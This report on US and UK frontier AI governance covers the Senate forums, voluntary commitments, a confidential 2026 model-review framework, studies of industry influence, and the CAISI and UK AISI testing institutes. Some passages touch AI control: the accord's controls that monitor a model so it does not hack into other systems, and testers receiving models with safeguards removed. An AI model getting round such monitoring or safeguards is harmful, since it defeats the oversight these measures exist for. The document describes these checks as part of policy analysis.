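In its most concrete proposal, the hosts encouraged the Appropriations Committee to reach at least $32 billion a year for AI innovation outside defence. The figure came from the final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Schmidt had chaired and which finished its work in 2021. An insider had therefore shaped the proposal before the forums began, though research funding was also the main request of industry guests at the second forum.

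Unions and academics got less of what they asked for. Bonnie Castillo, the head of National Nurses United, had asked for nurses to have a legal right to bargain over AI at work. The roadmap's workforce section encourages consultation with unions and more retraining, but does not include that right. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke, wanted to ban the use of uninterpretable systems for high-stakes purposes, unless no interpretable system was as accurate. The hosts suggested that committees explore "if and when an explainability requirement may be necessary".

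Companies therefore did better than their critics, at least on paper. But the roadmap bound nobody, and the hosts only "encouraged" the $32 billion, too. They supported considering a law on intimate images shared without consent, and Congress passed one in 2025, but it has little to do with how labs build or release frontier models. Congress never passed the broad AI legislation that Schumer had expected within months.

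### The voluntary commitments of July 2023

The White House had already reached its own agreement with the companies. On 21 July 2023 President Biden hosted representatives of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The seven companies promised, among other things, to have internal and external testers examine their models before release, to share information about risks, and to develop ways to mark AI-generated content. The White House published the full text. Eight more companies signed in September.

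No agency was responsible for checking whether the companies kept these promises, and the text included no penalty for breaking them. The Commerce Department's testing centre did not yet exist. Leading companies later agreed to share details with it and to follow the administration's guidelines on tests and transparency reports, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), but this was also voluntary.

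### The confidential framework of August 2026

By 2026 the White House was negotiating how the government would review particular models before release. In late April, officials briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on their early plans, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reports that the White House's cyber office also met separately with technology companies and with their trade groups.

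On 2 June President Trump ordered officials to write a framework for these reviews within 60 days. Under his order, a company can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the order requires confidentiality and nondisclosure protections for the models and expressly does not create a licensing system. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the framework covers, using benchmarks that may be classified.

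Officials presented the finished framework to companies on 4 August. *‘Baffling’* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic among those present, and *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Google also attended. Accounts differ on who else was there. Forlini's sources mentioned "a variety of smaller companies", while a source told Nolan that only a handful of companies were in the room. Both may be right, because *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) refers to several staff-level meetings that day.

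The White House said it would not publish the framework, so outsiders know about it mostly from unnamed people who attended or were briefed. By their account, it covers "closed" models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but it defines neither condition clearly. Under the framework, companies should submit models that are nearly ready for launch. During the review, the government would keep a model in a high-security environment and log access to it, and the company's employees might lose some access. A mix of officials would run the reviews, with no single agency in charge.

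Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, appear to fall outside the framework. That could help the companies that make them by leaving them with fewer obligations, but it could also hurt them if customers come to prefer models the government has reviewed. Even companies that work with open weights were unsure whether they could submit a model, according to Nolan.

Critics on both the left and the right objected to the framework. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute called it a "de facto licensing regime". Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, wanted a civilian agency to do the work in public and was co-sponsoring a bipartisan bill to require this. In September, 28 organisations, ranging from Americans for Prosperity on the right to Public Citizen on the left, asked Trump to publish the framework, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *More Than Two Dozen Organizations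 Urge White House to Make AI Framework* (2026). Their main economic argument, according to The Next Web's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026), was that the biggest labs could prepare for a review whose terms their competitors had never seen.

Members of Congress were also uninformed. Mark Warner, the vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, and four other Democratic senators pressed the administration to explain its standards, according to the Office of Senator Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). They requested an unclassified reply within 30 days in their letter, which appears as the Office of Senator Schiff's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026). The AEC had a legal duty to keep the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy informed, so on paper that committee never had to make such a request. If frontier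 AI has a closed circle, it largely excludes congressional overseers, who were part of the nuclear one.

There is a reasonable case for some secrecy, because attackers who know what the government tests for can work out what it doesn't check. The Next Web calls this the administration's strongest argument, though the administration had not made it publicly. But officials could keep the tests secret and still publish who conducts a review, how long it takes and which models qualify. A columnist at Semafor suspected that the government had little to hide yet because it was still working out how to evaluate these models. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

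### The September luncheon

On 29 September Trump hosted a private lunch at the White House for the heads of the largest AI companies. He then brought the executives out to the driveway, where they stood behind him while he answered reporters' questions for about half an hour, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

That evening Trump posted a one-page accord on social media. NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) lists the signatories as Trump, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI. *'We can't stifle it'* (Kinnard, 2026) reports that Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, was also at the lunch, but NPR does not name him as a signatory.

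The companies agreed to four layers of control, which Singh (2026), in *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives*, sets out:

- controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, partly so that it does not hack into other systems
- an internal team that makes sure those controls work
- an outside auditor who assesses them independently
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports.

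Some of the companies were already taking some of these steps. Under the accord, the signatories are to "meet regularly" to establish further standards themselves. The accord also says it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time".

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that about ten people would watch over it. He told reporters, "I think I'm seeing tremendous self-policing." ABC News later wrote that he had asked the companies to police themselves, but in the remark he was praising them for already doing it. A few days later Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, but by early November his administration had not said how it would monitor the companies. Amodei signed the accord but told reporters the same day that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

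### What the closed meetings decided

None of these meetings is known to have produced a rule that a company had to follow. The government did make one binding decision about frontier models that summer, when it put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June. The controls effectively took both models off the market. The government then worked with Anthropic on the models' security before they became available again.

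After that, a lab may hesitate to refuse a "voluntary" review, which partly supports Thierer's complaint about licensing. The White House holds the power. A monopoly can discipline its own members, as the AEC's staff sometimes did, so the export controls don't rule one out. But they fit presidential control better, especially since the framework rests on an executive order that a later president could withdraw.

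The companies may still have shaped the framework. The Next Web reports that a mandatory 90-day review became a voluntary 30-day one, and that collaboration replaced formal authority to evaluate models. Most labs would presumably prefer the weaker version, but The Next Web does not say who asked for the change, and it mentions disputes within the administration that had stalled AI policy before. Drafts and notes from the meetings would help settle the question. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, has sued to obtain the framework and the legal authority behind it. The framework would at least show what the companies agreed to.

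The labs involved have mostly stayed the same. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI signed both Biden's commitments and, three years later, Trump's accord. The other participants have changed a great deal since the Senate forums. Reports of the 2026 talks name company executives and government officials, but no union leaders, civil rights groups or independent researchers. This group is narrower than a circle of labs, specialists and regulators, since many of the specialists were outside it too. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, had speakers at two of Schumer's forums. In September 2026 it co-led the coalition asking to see the framework.

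## What policy experts and public comments say about company influence

Much of what companies do to influence AI policy leaves no public record. Witness lists, for example, don't include dinners with congressional staffers or grants to university labs. Researchers can ask people who work in AI policy what they have seen and read the public comments companies submit to federal agencies.

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, took the first approach. In January and February 2024, Wei ran 17 anonymous online interviews of 40 to 60 minutes each. The interviewees were one current and one former congressional staffer, five academics and other researchers, six people at American think tanks, advocacy groups or foundations, and four people at think tanks in the EU or Britain. The team found them through relevant institutions, published lists of AI policy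 experts, Google searches and personal referrals, and deliberately invited people with different politics and backgrounds.

The team contacted nobody who then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI, the broad category that includes frontier models. They give no reason, but they mention it directly after describing their efforts to reduce bias, and lab employees would have had an obvious interest in the findings. As a result, no interviewee could say, as a current employee, what a lab was trying to achieve. The interviews are best read as a record of what informed outsiders had seen or suspected by early 2024.

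### How companies exert influence

Wei showed the interviewees a table of possible channels of influence and asked which were most relevant to AI policy at the time. The counts show in how many of the 17 interviews the interviewees treated a channel as important, not how well the channel worked.

Agenda-setting came up most often, in 15 interviews. It means influencing which problems officials discuss and which solutions they consider, an idea Wei and colleagues trace partly to Bachrach and Baratz. Interviewees described companies telling policymakers that regulation would make America lose its race with China. A think-tank executive thought voluntary promises, such as those the labs made at the White House in 2023, in effect set the agenda for later rules. The former congressional staffer said companies like to argue about technical details, where they know far more than anyone else. The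 staffer compared this to debating strategy with the military using the military's own statistics.

In thirteen interviews, experts named advocacy, which is direct contact with officials at private meetings, panels and social events. One interviewee had been to dinners that stretched the gift limits as far as possible. Trade associations also advocate, and the serving congressional staffer said they generally lobbied against any regulation of general-purpose AI.

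Ten experts named academic capture, in which companies influence researchers who then influence policy. Universities often lack the computers needed to study large models, so their researchers depend on companies that have them. A company can also support academics who already agree with it, without having to change anyone's mind. An AI ethics researcher recalled asking a small group of strong critics of corporate influence at a conference how many had ever been affiliated with DeepMind, and a large percentage had.

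Nine interviews named information management, which means withholding facts or choosing which ones to release. One example was OpenAI's decision to disclose less about GPT-4 than it had about earlier models. Seven interviews named status. An employee of an EU think tank said some officials wanted to be close to "the cool tech CEO", and executives who opposed regulation dismissed outside experts as out of date. Seven interviews named media capture, for instance through sponsored articles and events that companies host with news outlets. However, the two congressional interviewees pointed out that some outlets are very hostile to technology companies.

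Donations and gifts came up as important in only four interviews. This is probably the most outdated of the counts, because a political fund backed by AI investors and executives has since pledged tens of millions of dollars.

Interviewees disagreed about the seriousness of the revolving door between government and industry, which bears most directly on closed membership. One recalled that Schumer's top aide had gone to Microsoft, which then became the only company with two people at the first Senate forum. An executive at an advocacy group compared AI to nuclear energy in the 1950s, because there were so few credible experts who had no ties to industry and would not seek a job there after leaving government. Two people at think tanks did not think the revolving door was a major problem yet.

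### Was policy already captured?

Most interviewees did not think American AI policy had been captured, though many worried about how much influence companies had. Wei and colleagues also caution against that conclusion, partly because people want such different things from regulation. The interviewees named 14 goals for it. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, and no other goal came up in more than seven.

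Most of them feared weak rules or no rules. Public debate at the time often focused on the opposite danger, that big companies would ask for strict rules to keep out competitors. Only three interviewees discussed this possibility, and two of them were doubtful. One said AI developers did not yet have enough of a business to think about protecting it. The other, an economist, thought legal barriers were irrelevant when training a model could cost a billion dollars.

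The judgement that policy was not captured may have come too early if the danger was an absence of rules. Congress has still passed no broad law on frontier AI. President Trump revoked Biden's main AI order and, in his 2025 action plan, warned against "smothering" AI in bureaucracy (quoted in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, 2025). So the outcome most interviewees feared has largely happened at the federal level. It is less clear that companies caused it, because the change followed an election and Trump could have opposed regulation without being lobbied. California's SB 53 also puts obligations on frontier models, so companies have not prevented rules everywhere.

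The federal government can also hurt a lab, as it did with the export controls on Anthropic's models. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) describes a danger opposite to capture, in which officials use safety oversight to punish labs that have fallen out of political favour. Wei and colleagues would not have found much of this, since they asked only about companies' influence on government.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, listed 27 mechanisms of capture and looked for them in 100 news articles. Researchers had shared 25 of the articles in a private forum, and the other 75 were Reuters stories from around the time of three international AI summits between late 2023 and early 2025. The team found 249 instances, and 89 of the articles contained at least one.

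This is weaker evidence of capture than it sounds, because the mechanisms Birhane and colleagues looked for include hyping a product and disregarding existing law, which a company can do without changing any policy. Two people labelled each of the 100 articles separately before agreeing on a final answer, and they initially chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the articles from the forum but only 3 percent of the Reuters stories, so the results depended heavily on who picked the articles. Birhane and colleagues say they were not trying to measure the extent of capture. Their finding about which arguments were most common is more useful. These were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest is at stake. Wei's interviewees had described much the same arguments as part of agenda-setting.

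### Is AI especially prone to capture?

Thomas Metcalf argued in *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025) that powerful organisations could use safety rules to enrich themselves unjustly, according to the abstract reproduced on the website Longterm Wiki. The R Street Institute has given a similar warning. In *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), Dickinson draws three premises from Metcalf: innovation is fast, companies know more than regulators, and a few companies hold most of the resources.

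AI changes quickly, so what a regulator learns about the industry soon goes out of date. This can hurt insiders too, because a rule written to suit a company's current methods may not suit its next model. The Atomic Energy Commission, for example, was weaker after the rush of reactor orders in the late 1960s than before it.

The premise about information has better support. Dickinson cites a 2025 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, on "a severe shortage of federal staff with AI expertise". He adds that even expert officials would not know how companies adjust systems already in use or weigh one aim against another. The nine interviews about information management also support the premise. Still, a company gains most from an official's ignorance when the official has nobody else to ask, and academics and non-profits can also supply information.

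The usual argument is that companies organise to influence a rule and voters don't, because each company has a lot at stake and each voter has very little. This fits an industry with only a handful of labs, but it depends on the companies wanting the same thing. Labs that keep their models closed may want quite different rules from companies that publish theirs for download.

Dickinson's main example is California's 2018 privacy law. A wealthy property developer had funded a ballot initiative that would have given voters strong privacy rights, and legislators rushed to pass their own law to head it off. Some of its language came from lobbyists and industry insiders, who softened the requirements. Small firms were also likely to bear a disproportionate share of the compliance costs. Dickinson sees this as capture, and the companies did get a weaker law. But an outsider forced them to accept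 that law by threatening to use another venue, the ballot, and members of a policy monopoly are supposed to be able to prevent that.

Even if all three premises hold, companies could use their advantages for different ends. The former congressional staffer told Wei that big companies might want their existing practices written into law, so that competitors would have to meet the same standard. Metcalf has a similar fear. The same advantages would also help a company that wanted no law.

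### Who gives regulators evidence?

Before a federal agency issues a rule, it normally publishes a draft, accepts written comments from anyone and has to consider them. Agencies also invite comments when they are only gathering information. If companies used their knowledge to dominate regulators, one might expect their comments to contain more evidence than anyone else's.

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*. They searched the Federal Register for terms such as "frontier model" and "large language model". They kept 40 proposed rules and requests for information from ten agencies that were strongly related to AI and had led to some government response. These drew 13,698 comments, but the study covers only 2,664. Most of the comments they dropped, 10,452, were shorter than two pages. Individuals wrote 8,327 of these short comments, and nearly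 all the rest were form letters.

They then tested an AI model on 101 comments that people had labelled by hand. It found about 90 percent of the sentences with citations, and about 82 percent of the sentences it picked out did contain one. The team used the model to extract the citations, then sorted the cited sources into four types: research articles, legal sources, government documents and websites. They also sorted the commenters into six groups, the largest of which was businesses, with 709 comments. The table gives the number of citations in a comment of typical length, estimated from the study's ratios.

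| Commenter | Citations in a typical comment | Research articles cited, compared with businesses |
|---|---|---|
| University | 9.6 | About 8 times as many |
| Civil society organisation | 9.3 | About 3 times as many |
| Government body | 8.6 | About 6 times as many |
| Trade association or coalition | 6.7 | About the same |
| Business | 4.0 | – |
| Individual | 2.5 | About 0.6 times as many |

Businesses cited sources less than any other kind of organisation did, and many of their citations were to websites. Trade associations relied more on legal and government sources. Tran and colleagues suggest a division of labour in which companies write from their own experience and their trade associations make the legal case.

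This is good evidence against one version of capture, in which companies overwhelm officials with technical material, a tactic only one of Wei's interviewees had mentioned. It is weaker evidence that companies lack an information advantage. A lab can describe how its own model behaved in a test without citing anybody, and an official may find that more useful than a list of references. The "website" category also mixes blog posts with technical reports, so it may include some serious company research.

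Tran and colleagues call civil society groups "honest brokers", who widen a regulator's options, and businesses "issue advocates", who narrow them. The data do not fully support these labels, because the study did not record which policies each comment supported, and a campaign group can cite thirty sources that all support the same conclusion.

Commenters of every kind also cited their own work to regulators. More than half did so at least once, but 38 of the 779 commenters accounted for 55 percent of all self-citations. Most of these 38 were not companies. They included 13 civil society organisations, 9 universities and 6 trade associations, alongside 10 businesses.

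### Open to everyone, easier for some

Comment periods widen access because anyone can take part, whereas Schumer's forums required an invitation. Thousands of individuals submitted comments about AI. But a short letter probably achieves little. Tran and colleagues cite earlier research that found mass comment campaigns had little measurable effect on final rules, and a survey in which 115 former Environmental Protection Agency officials said they valued data and technical recommendations. Writing that kind of comment takes staff. Companies have such staff, but so do universities and advocacy groups, so the process favours organisations over individuals more clearly than it favours industry over its critics.

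Political scientists disagree about whether businesses then get more of what they ask for. Early studies found little sign that they do, while later work by Susan Webb Yackee and colleagues found that businesses had disproportionate influence on final rules. Alexander Love's *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026) examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. When an agency cited a comment, it left the binding text unchanged about two-thirds of the time. Agencies often cited comments from well-resourced groups only to reject them, a practice Love thinks helps agencies defend their rules in court.

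For frontier AI, the larger problem may be that important decisions are never opened to public comment. For example, the public had no text to comment on when the White House wrote its framework for reviewing models. Many of the AI proposals that Tran and colleagues studied have also not led to a regulation, so there is no final rule to compare with the comments.

A government may do what a company asked without having been influenced by it. In March 2025 OpenAI wrote to the White House about the administration's planned AI action plan and, according to Dickinson, recommended banning models from the Chinese lab DeepSeek. The next month the *New York Times* reported that the government was targeting DeepSeek. OpenAI may have persuaded officials, or they may already have been worried about Chinese AI. Telling which would require knowing what they were planning before the letter arrived.

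## Government safety institutes: who staffs them and what they need from labs

The United States and Britain each founded a small institute in 2023 so that officials could test AI models themselves instead of relying on the labs' claims about them. Both institutes hire people from the labs and need a lab's permission to see its model before release. If a closed circle governs frontier AI, these institutes are a likely place to find it, because lab employees, specialists and officials meet there to discuss work the public rarely sees.

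The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), as it is now called, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and technical standards. It tests American and foreign models and helps companies write voluntary standards. According to SSTI, a non-profit that follows science policy, it has also been the industry's main federal contact for testing since it was first renamed in June 2025.

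The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It says it tests models before and after release, briefs policymakers, does its own research and has more than £15 million to give to outside researchers. Neither institute can forbid a release.

### How a test before release works

No American law requires a lab to show the government an unreleased model, so CAISI has to negotiate access with each company before it can test one. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in 2024, under the institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly (Insurance Journal, 2025). The Trump administration later renegotiated both to fit its priorities, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

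The lab then hands over the model, often with its safeguards weakened or removed, because refusals can keep testers from seeing what the model would do for someone who got around them. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the notice of the May agreements, says that experts from other agencies may take part and that some testing can take place on classified systems. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased.

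The notice names national security as the main concern but doesn't specify who chooses the tests or how much time a lab must allow for them. Under a voluntary agreement, a lab can presumably negotiate both.

Afterwards, CAISI gives its findings to the lab, which decides whether to change anything and when to release. NIST describes the result as "voluntary product improvements". An analysis by the AI news site Transformer, *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, points out that nobody in the federal government or at the labs has a legal duty to listen to CAISI. Congress has not written CAISI's responsibilities into law, so a commerce secretary can change them with a press release, as Howard Lutnick did in 2025.

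President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), added another route for government access to models. It gives the work to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). These agencies must consult the commerce secretary, through the director of NIST, but the order never mentions CAISI. The government gets a model for 30 days before the lab shares it with other "trusted partners", whom officials help to choose, so it may have access well before the public launch. Participation is also voluntary, although a legal commentary on Mondaq warns that a lab that stays out may attract national security scrutiny and damage its reputation.

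The order also affects who may publish evaluations. CAISI used to release some of its own, but now the agencies in charge of the classified tests share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Republican Senator Ted Budd reads the order as leaving that choice to the director of the NSA.

UK AISI has no regulatory powers and also works with labs by agreement. It says its collaborations give it "privileged access" to companies' models and to how they are developed, and that it supports the companies' safety decisions. A tester that helps a lab decide what is safe sees more than an outsider would, but it may find it harder to criticise the decision later.

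### Who moved between the labs and the institutes

Most people who know how to test a frontier model learned it at a lab or close to one. The table lists senior people who have worked both at labs and in government. The shortest of these moves was Collin Burns's, which Mitchell (2026) covered in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* for the Daily Signal, a conservative news site.

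| Person | Post at the institute | Lab | Dates | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collin Burns | Director, CAISSI | Previously Anthropic and OpenAI | April 2026, for four days | Mitchell; Transformer |
| Paul Christiano | Head of AI safety, CAISSI | Previously OpenAI, where he led work on alignment | In post in July 2026 | Transformer |
| Elizabeth Kelly | First director, CAISSI | Anthropic, after she left | Director from February 2024 to February 2025 | Insurance Journal, for the dates |
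| Jade Leung | Chief technology officer, UK AISI | Previously OpenAI, where she led the governance team | In post in July 2026 | AI Security Institute; Transformer |
| Geoffrey Irving and Chris Summerfield | Chief scientist and research director, UK AISI | Between them, previously OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Institute gives no dates | AI Security Institute |

Most of these moves were into government, but Kelly left for a company whose access agreement her institute had negotiated. These are only the most visible people, and UK AISI alone has more than 100 technical staff, so the table can't show what share of either institute's staff came from a lab or left for one.

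The institutes' leaders have often come from outside the labs. Chris Fall, who replaced Burns, had been an Energy Department official in Trump's first term. Arvind Raman, who now runs CAISI as acting director while also heading NIST, was an engineering dean at Purdue University. UK AISI's interim director, Adam Beaumont, was the chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Former lab researchers mostly work one level down, where they decide how to test models and what the results mean.

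American ethics law allows people to move from AI labs into government but limits the work they can do there. A federal criminal statute forbids officials to take part in a particular matter that would affect their own finances. A tester who owns shares in a lab therefore normally has to sell them, stay out of work that affects that lab, or get a waiver, though some small holdings are exempt. A separate rule generally keeps officials out of matters involving an employer they left within the past year, unless their agency decides it needs them.

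A former official may never represent a company before the government on a specific matter, such as a contract, in which he took a substantial personal part. He can still work for the company and advise it privately. In Britain, civil servants must declare relevant interests, and the Business Appointment Rules let the government attach conditions or a waiting period to a job they take soon after leaving.

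These are general rules for large governments, and they are awkward to apply to a tiny industry. If there are about five frontier labs, a director who stays out of matters involving one of them misses a large part of the job. UK AISI's public page lists its leaders' earlier employers but not what shares they hold or which tests they sit out, so an outsider can't tell whether someone who came from OpenAI still stands to gain if the company does well.

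### Does hiring specialists make the government more dependent?

CAISI needs the labs at almost every stage of its work on closed American models, because the labs own the models and know how they were trained. The labs can also offer CAISI's staff higher pay. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants a larger CAISI, reports that policymakers get few briefings on frontier AI and that these tend to be "high-level and sanitized". Weeks after Anthropic released its Mythos model, which could carry out large cyberattacks largely by itself, CISA, the agency responsible for protecting the country's critical infrastructure, still had no access to it.

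The think tank's estimates assume a salary of $195,200 for a technical employee, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington, and it expects senior researchers to need more. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a House committee in July 2026 that specialists could easily earn more in the private sector. According to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, he wanted an organisation that could recruit talented people for "tours of duty". But officials who expect to return to a lab after a temporary post have some reason to avoid antagonising one.

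The usual defence of hiring specialists is that it makes a government less dependent on companies. Evaluators have to interpret test results as well as run the tests. A model may do badly because the testers gave it poor tools or because a question was flawed, and it may do well by brute force. To tell, evaluators have to try different set-ups and read hundreds of pages of the model's reasoning. Someone who used to do this work at a lab can check what a result means, while an official without the skill has to ask the lab.

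Skilled staff can make a government safety institute less dependent on labs for expertise, but the institute may still need a lab's permission to test its models. CAISI, the US institute, needed nobody's permission to evaluate models from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, because anyone can download them. However good its staff are, it still needs permission to evaluate closed American models, and only a legal right of access would change that.

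Britain's experience gives the reply some support. OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable all credit UK AISI with finding vulnerabilities but credit CAISI with none, Transformer reports. Several of UK AISI's leaders came from labs, and the institute still found faults in their former employers' products. The documents are weaker evidence about CAISI, because it may have reported its findings in classified form and labs choose what their own documents include. UK AISI also has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing, so it has less need to borrow companies' machines.

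### What the two governments spend

Congress gave CAISI $10 million a year for fiscal years 2024 to 2026. A $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, brings the 2026 total to about $15 million. In its research plans, Britain's science department set UK AISI's budget at £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million a year after that until 2029/30 (DSIT, 2025).

ABC News puts UK AISI's budget at about eight times CAISSI's, while Transformer puts it at almost six times, mainly because Transformer counts the loan. Transformer also reports that UK AISI has more than three times as many staff.

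| Budget | Amount per year | Source |
|---|---|---|
| CAISSI, from Congress | $10 million | FedScoop |
| CAISSI in 2026, with the loan | About $15 million | Institute for Progress |
| CAISSI under a pending House bill | $20 million | FedScoop |
| A minimal CAISSI, as estimated by the think tank | $26 million | Institute for Progress |
| The president's request for CAISSI in 2027 | $27 million | Institute for Progress |
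| A CAISSI able to do all its assigned tasks | $84 million | Institute for Progress |
| UK AISI, from 2026/27 | £60 million | DSIT |

Almost nobody on record defends the low figure. The White House asked for more, and Kratsios said CAISSI could "certainly benefit from more resources". Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the House bill, thinks it will need close to $100 million a year. The House science committee approved his bill unanimously in June 2026. In committee, Obernolte offered an amendment to raise the sum to $100 million but withdrew it, saying it was too early to know exactly what CAISSI would need. Transformer's sources attributed the withdrawal to a House rule that stopped the committee from authorising more than $20 million.

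In *Building A Stronger AI Safety Authority*, a newsletter introducing its June 2026 policy blueprint, OpenAI also called for CAISSI to have permanent funding, freer hiring and access to classified computers. It said release decisions should remain with developers and did not want CAISSI to approve or block releases.

### How the White House took over in 2026

CAISI's year of upheaval began in April, when the Commerce Department chose Burns as director. He was out within days. People familiar with the matter told the Daily Signal that Burns was still being onboarded when Commerce picked Fall instead. A department official said the department had decided to change direction. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, the *Washington Post* reported that the White House removed Burns after realising he had worked for Anthropic. Transformer also attributes his removal partly to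 the administration's hostility to the company. Burns had worked at OpenAI too, but these reports do not give that as a reason.

A few days after CAISSI announced the May agreements, the notice disappeared from its website. Reuters reported the deletion in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* but could get no explanation at the time. CNN later reported that the White House had asked for the deletion because the notice would conflict with the order Trump was about to sign. Deleting the notice didn't necessarily end the agreements, and Transformer's sources said in July that CAISSI was still testing models as before.

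In June the administration told CAISSI to pause its public reports on models while officials carried out the new order, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. On 26 June Senator Budd wrote to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, supporting the NSA's part in testing but asking them to let CAISSI publish as much as possible (Budd, 2026). He argued that its reports helped outside researchers and warned American businesses about security flaws in Chinese models.

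Fall resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that his appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to name a successor within weeks (*Scoop*, 2026). It had not done so by early November.

In August Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China, asked Lutnick to justify the departures, the deleted notice and the blocked reports. Khanna (2026) was especially concerned that CAISSI had stopped publishing on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, even though the administration had assigned it that work in its AI plan. The pause had at least one exception, which his letter also cites: in July NIST posted a preliminary assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 by CAISSI and UK AISI.

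CAISSI's reporting lines changed next. On 12 October The Information, a technology news site, reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage CAISSI, according to Reuters' summary of the story, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official blamed poor coordination with Commerce. In November two former government officials said that CAISSI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News.

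Critics of the new arrangement fear that politics will affect the findings, or that officials will soften them to please the industry. Others think CAISI could gain prominence and money from being closer to the president. Both could happen. Because CAISI no longer publishes most of its results, outsiders would have trouble noticing if somebody changed a finding.

### Can so weak a body anchor a monopoly?

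Unlike the Atomic Energy Commission, which could refuse a reactor a licence, CAISSI has no power to block anything. Since April it has not reliably controlled its own website or the choice of its director.

Transformer found little sign that CAISSI's tests influenced the decision to impose export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in June. CAISSI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and officials briefed Fall on what it could do. Transformer instead describes a struggle among people close to the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. The Commerce Department houses CAISSI, but it used its power to license exports to stop Anthropic, and threatened the company with "prompt criminal and civil penalties", according to the Miami Herald. Export control experts doubted that this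 power covered a model that customers use remotely.

A weak tester might still suit the labs, since a company can point to a government evaluation that had no power to stop it. OpenAI's blueprint invites this suspicion because it would make CAISSI's evaluations mandatory but not binding, and would preempt state laws on the same risks, as the newsletter writer Zvi notes in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, found that a lab could also release its model once a deadline passed, even if CAISSI had not finished testing. The requirement's strength would therefore depend on whether CAISSI had enough staff to finish in time. If Congress passed the blueprint without funding that staff, the states would lose some of their power over the labs, with little federal power to replace it.

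That would move frontier AI closer to a monopoly, because a single institution would handle the issue. A draft House bill, the Great American AI Act, goes further in one respect: it would take CAISSI out of NIST and let it license the private auditors who examine labs, so CAISSI would decide which specialists could do that work. But Transformer reports that most Democrats thought the draft's preemption clause too broad, which all but ended its chances in that Congress. CAISSI's budget was still $10 million in November. If OpenAI belongs to a circle that controls policy, it should not have had this much trouble getting a small agency funded, especially when the White House and both parties supported more money.

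The institutes fit the account of closed technical venues better, at least until 2026. CAISI's testing continued after Trump replaced Biden, though the institute was renamed and its agreements were renegotiated, with Christiano in charge of AI safety. UK AISI is the clearer example, because a Conservative government founded it and the Labour government that followed has planned its funding to 2030. Leung also advises the prime minister on AI, which gives the institute's specialists direct access to the top of government. But UK AISI doesn't make the rules for the labs, most of which are American.

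In Washington, the events of 2026 look more like presidential control than control by a closed circle. Such a circle would normally treat experience at a leading lab as a qualification, but for Burns it was apparently the reason he lost the job. Company leaders also didn't need CAISI to be heard. According to *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026), Trump postponed the 21 May signing of his testing order, reportedly after calls from Sacks and technology executives. He signed a narrower version twelve days later.

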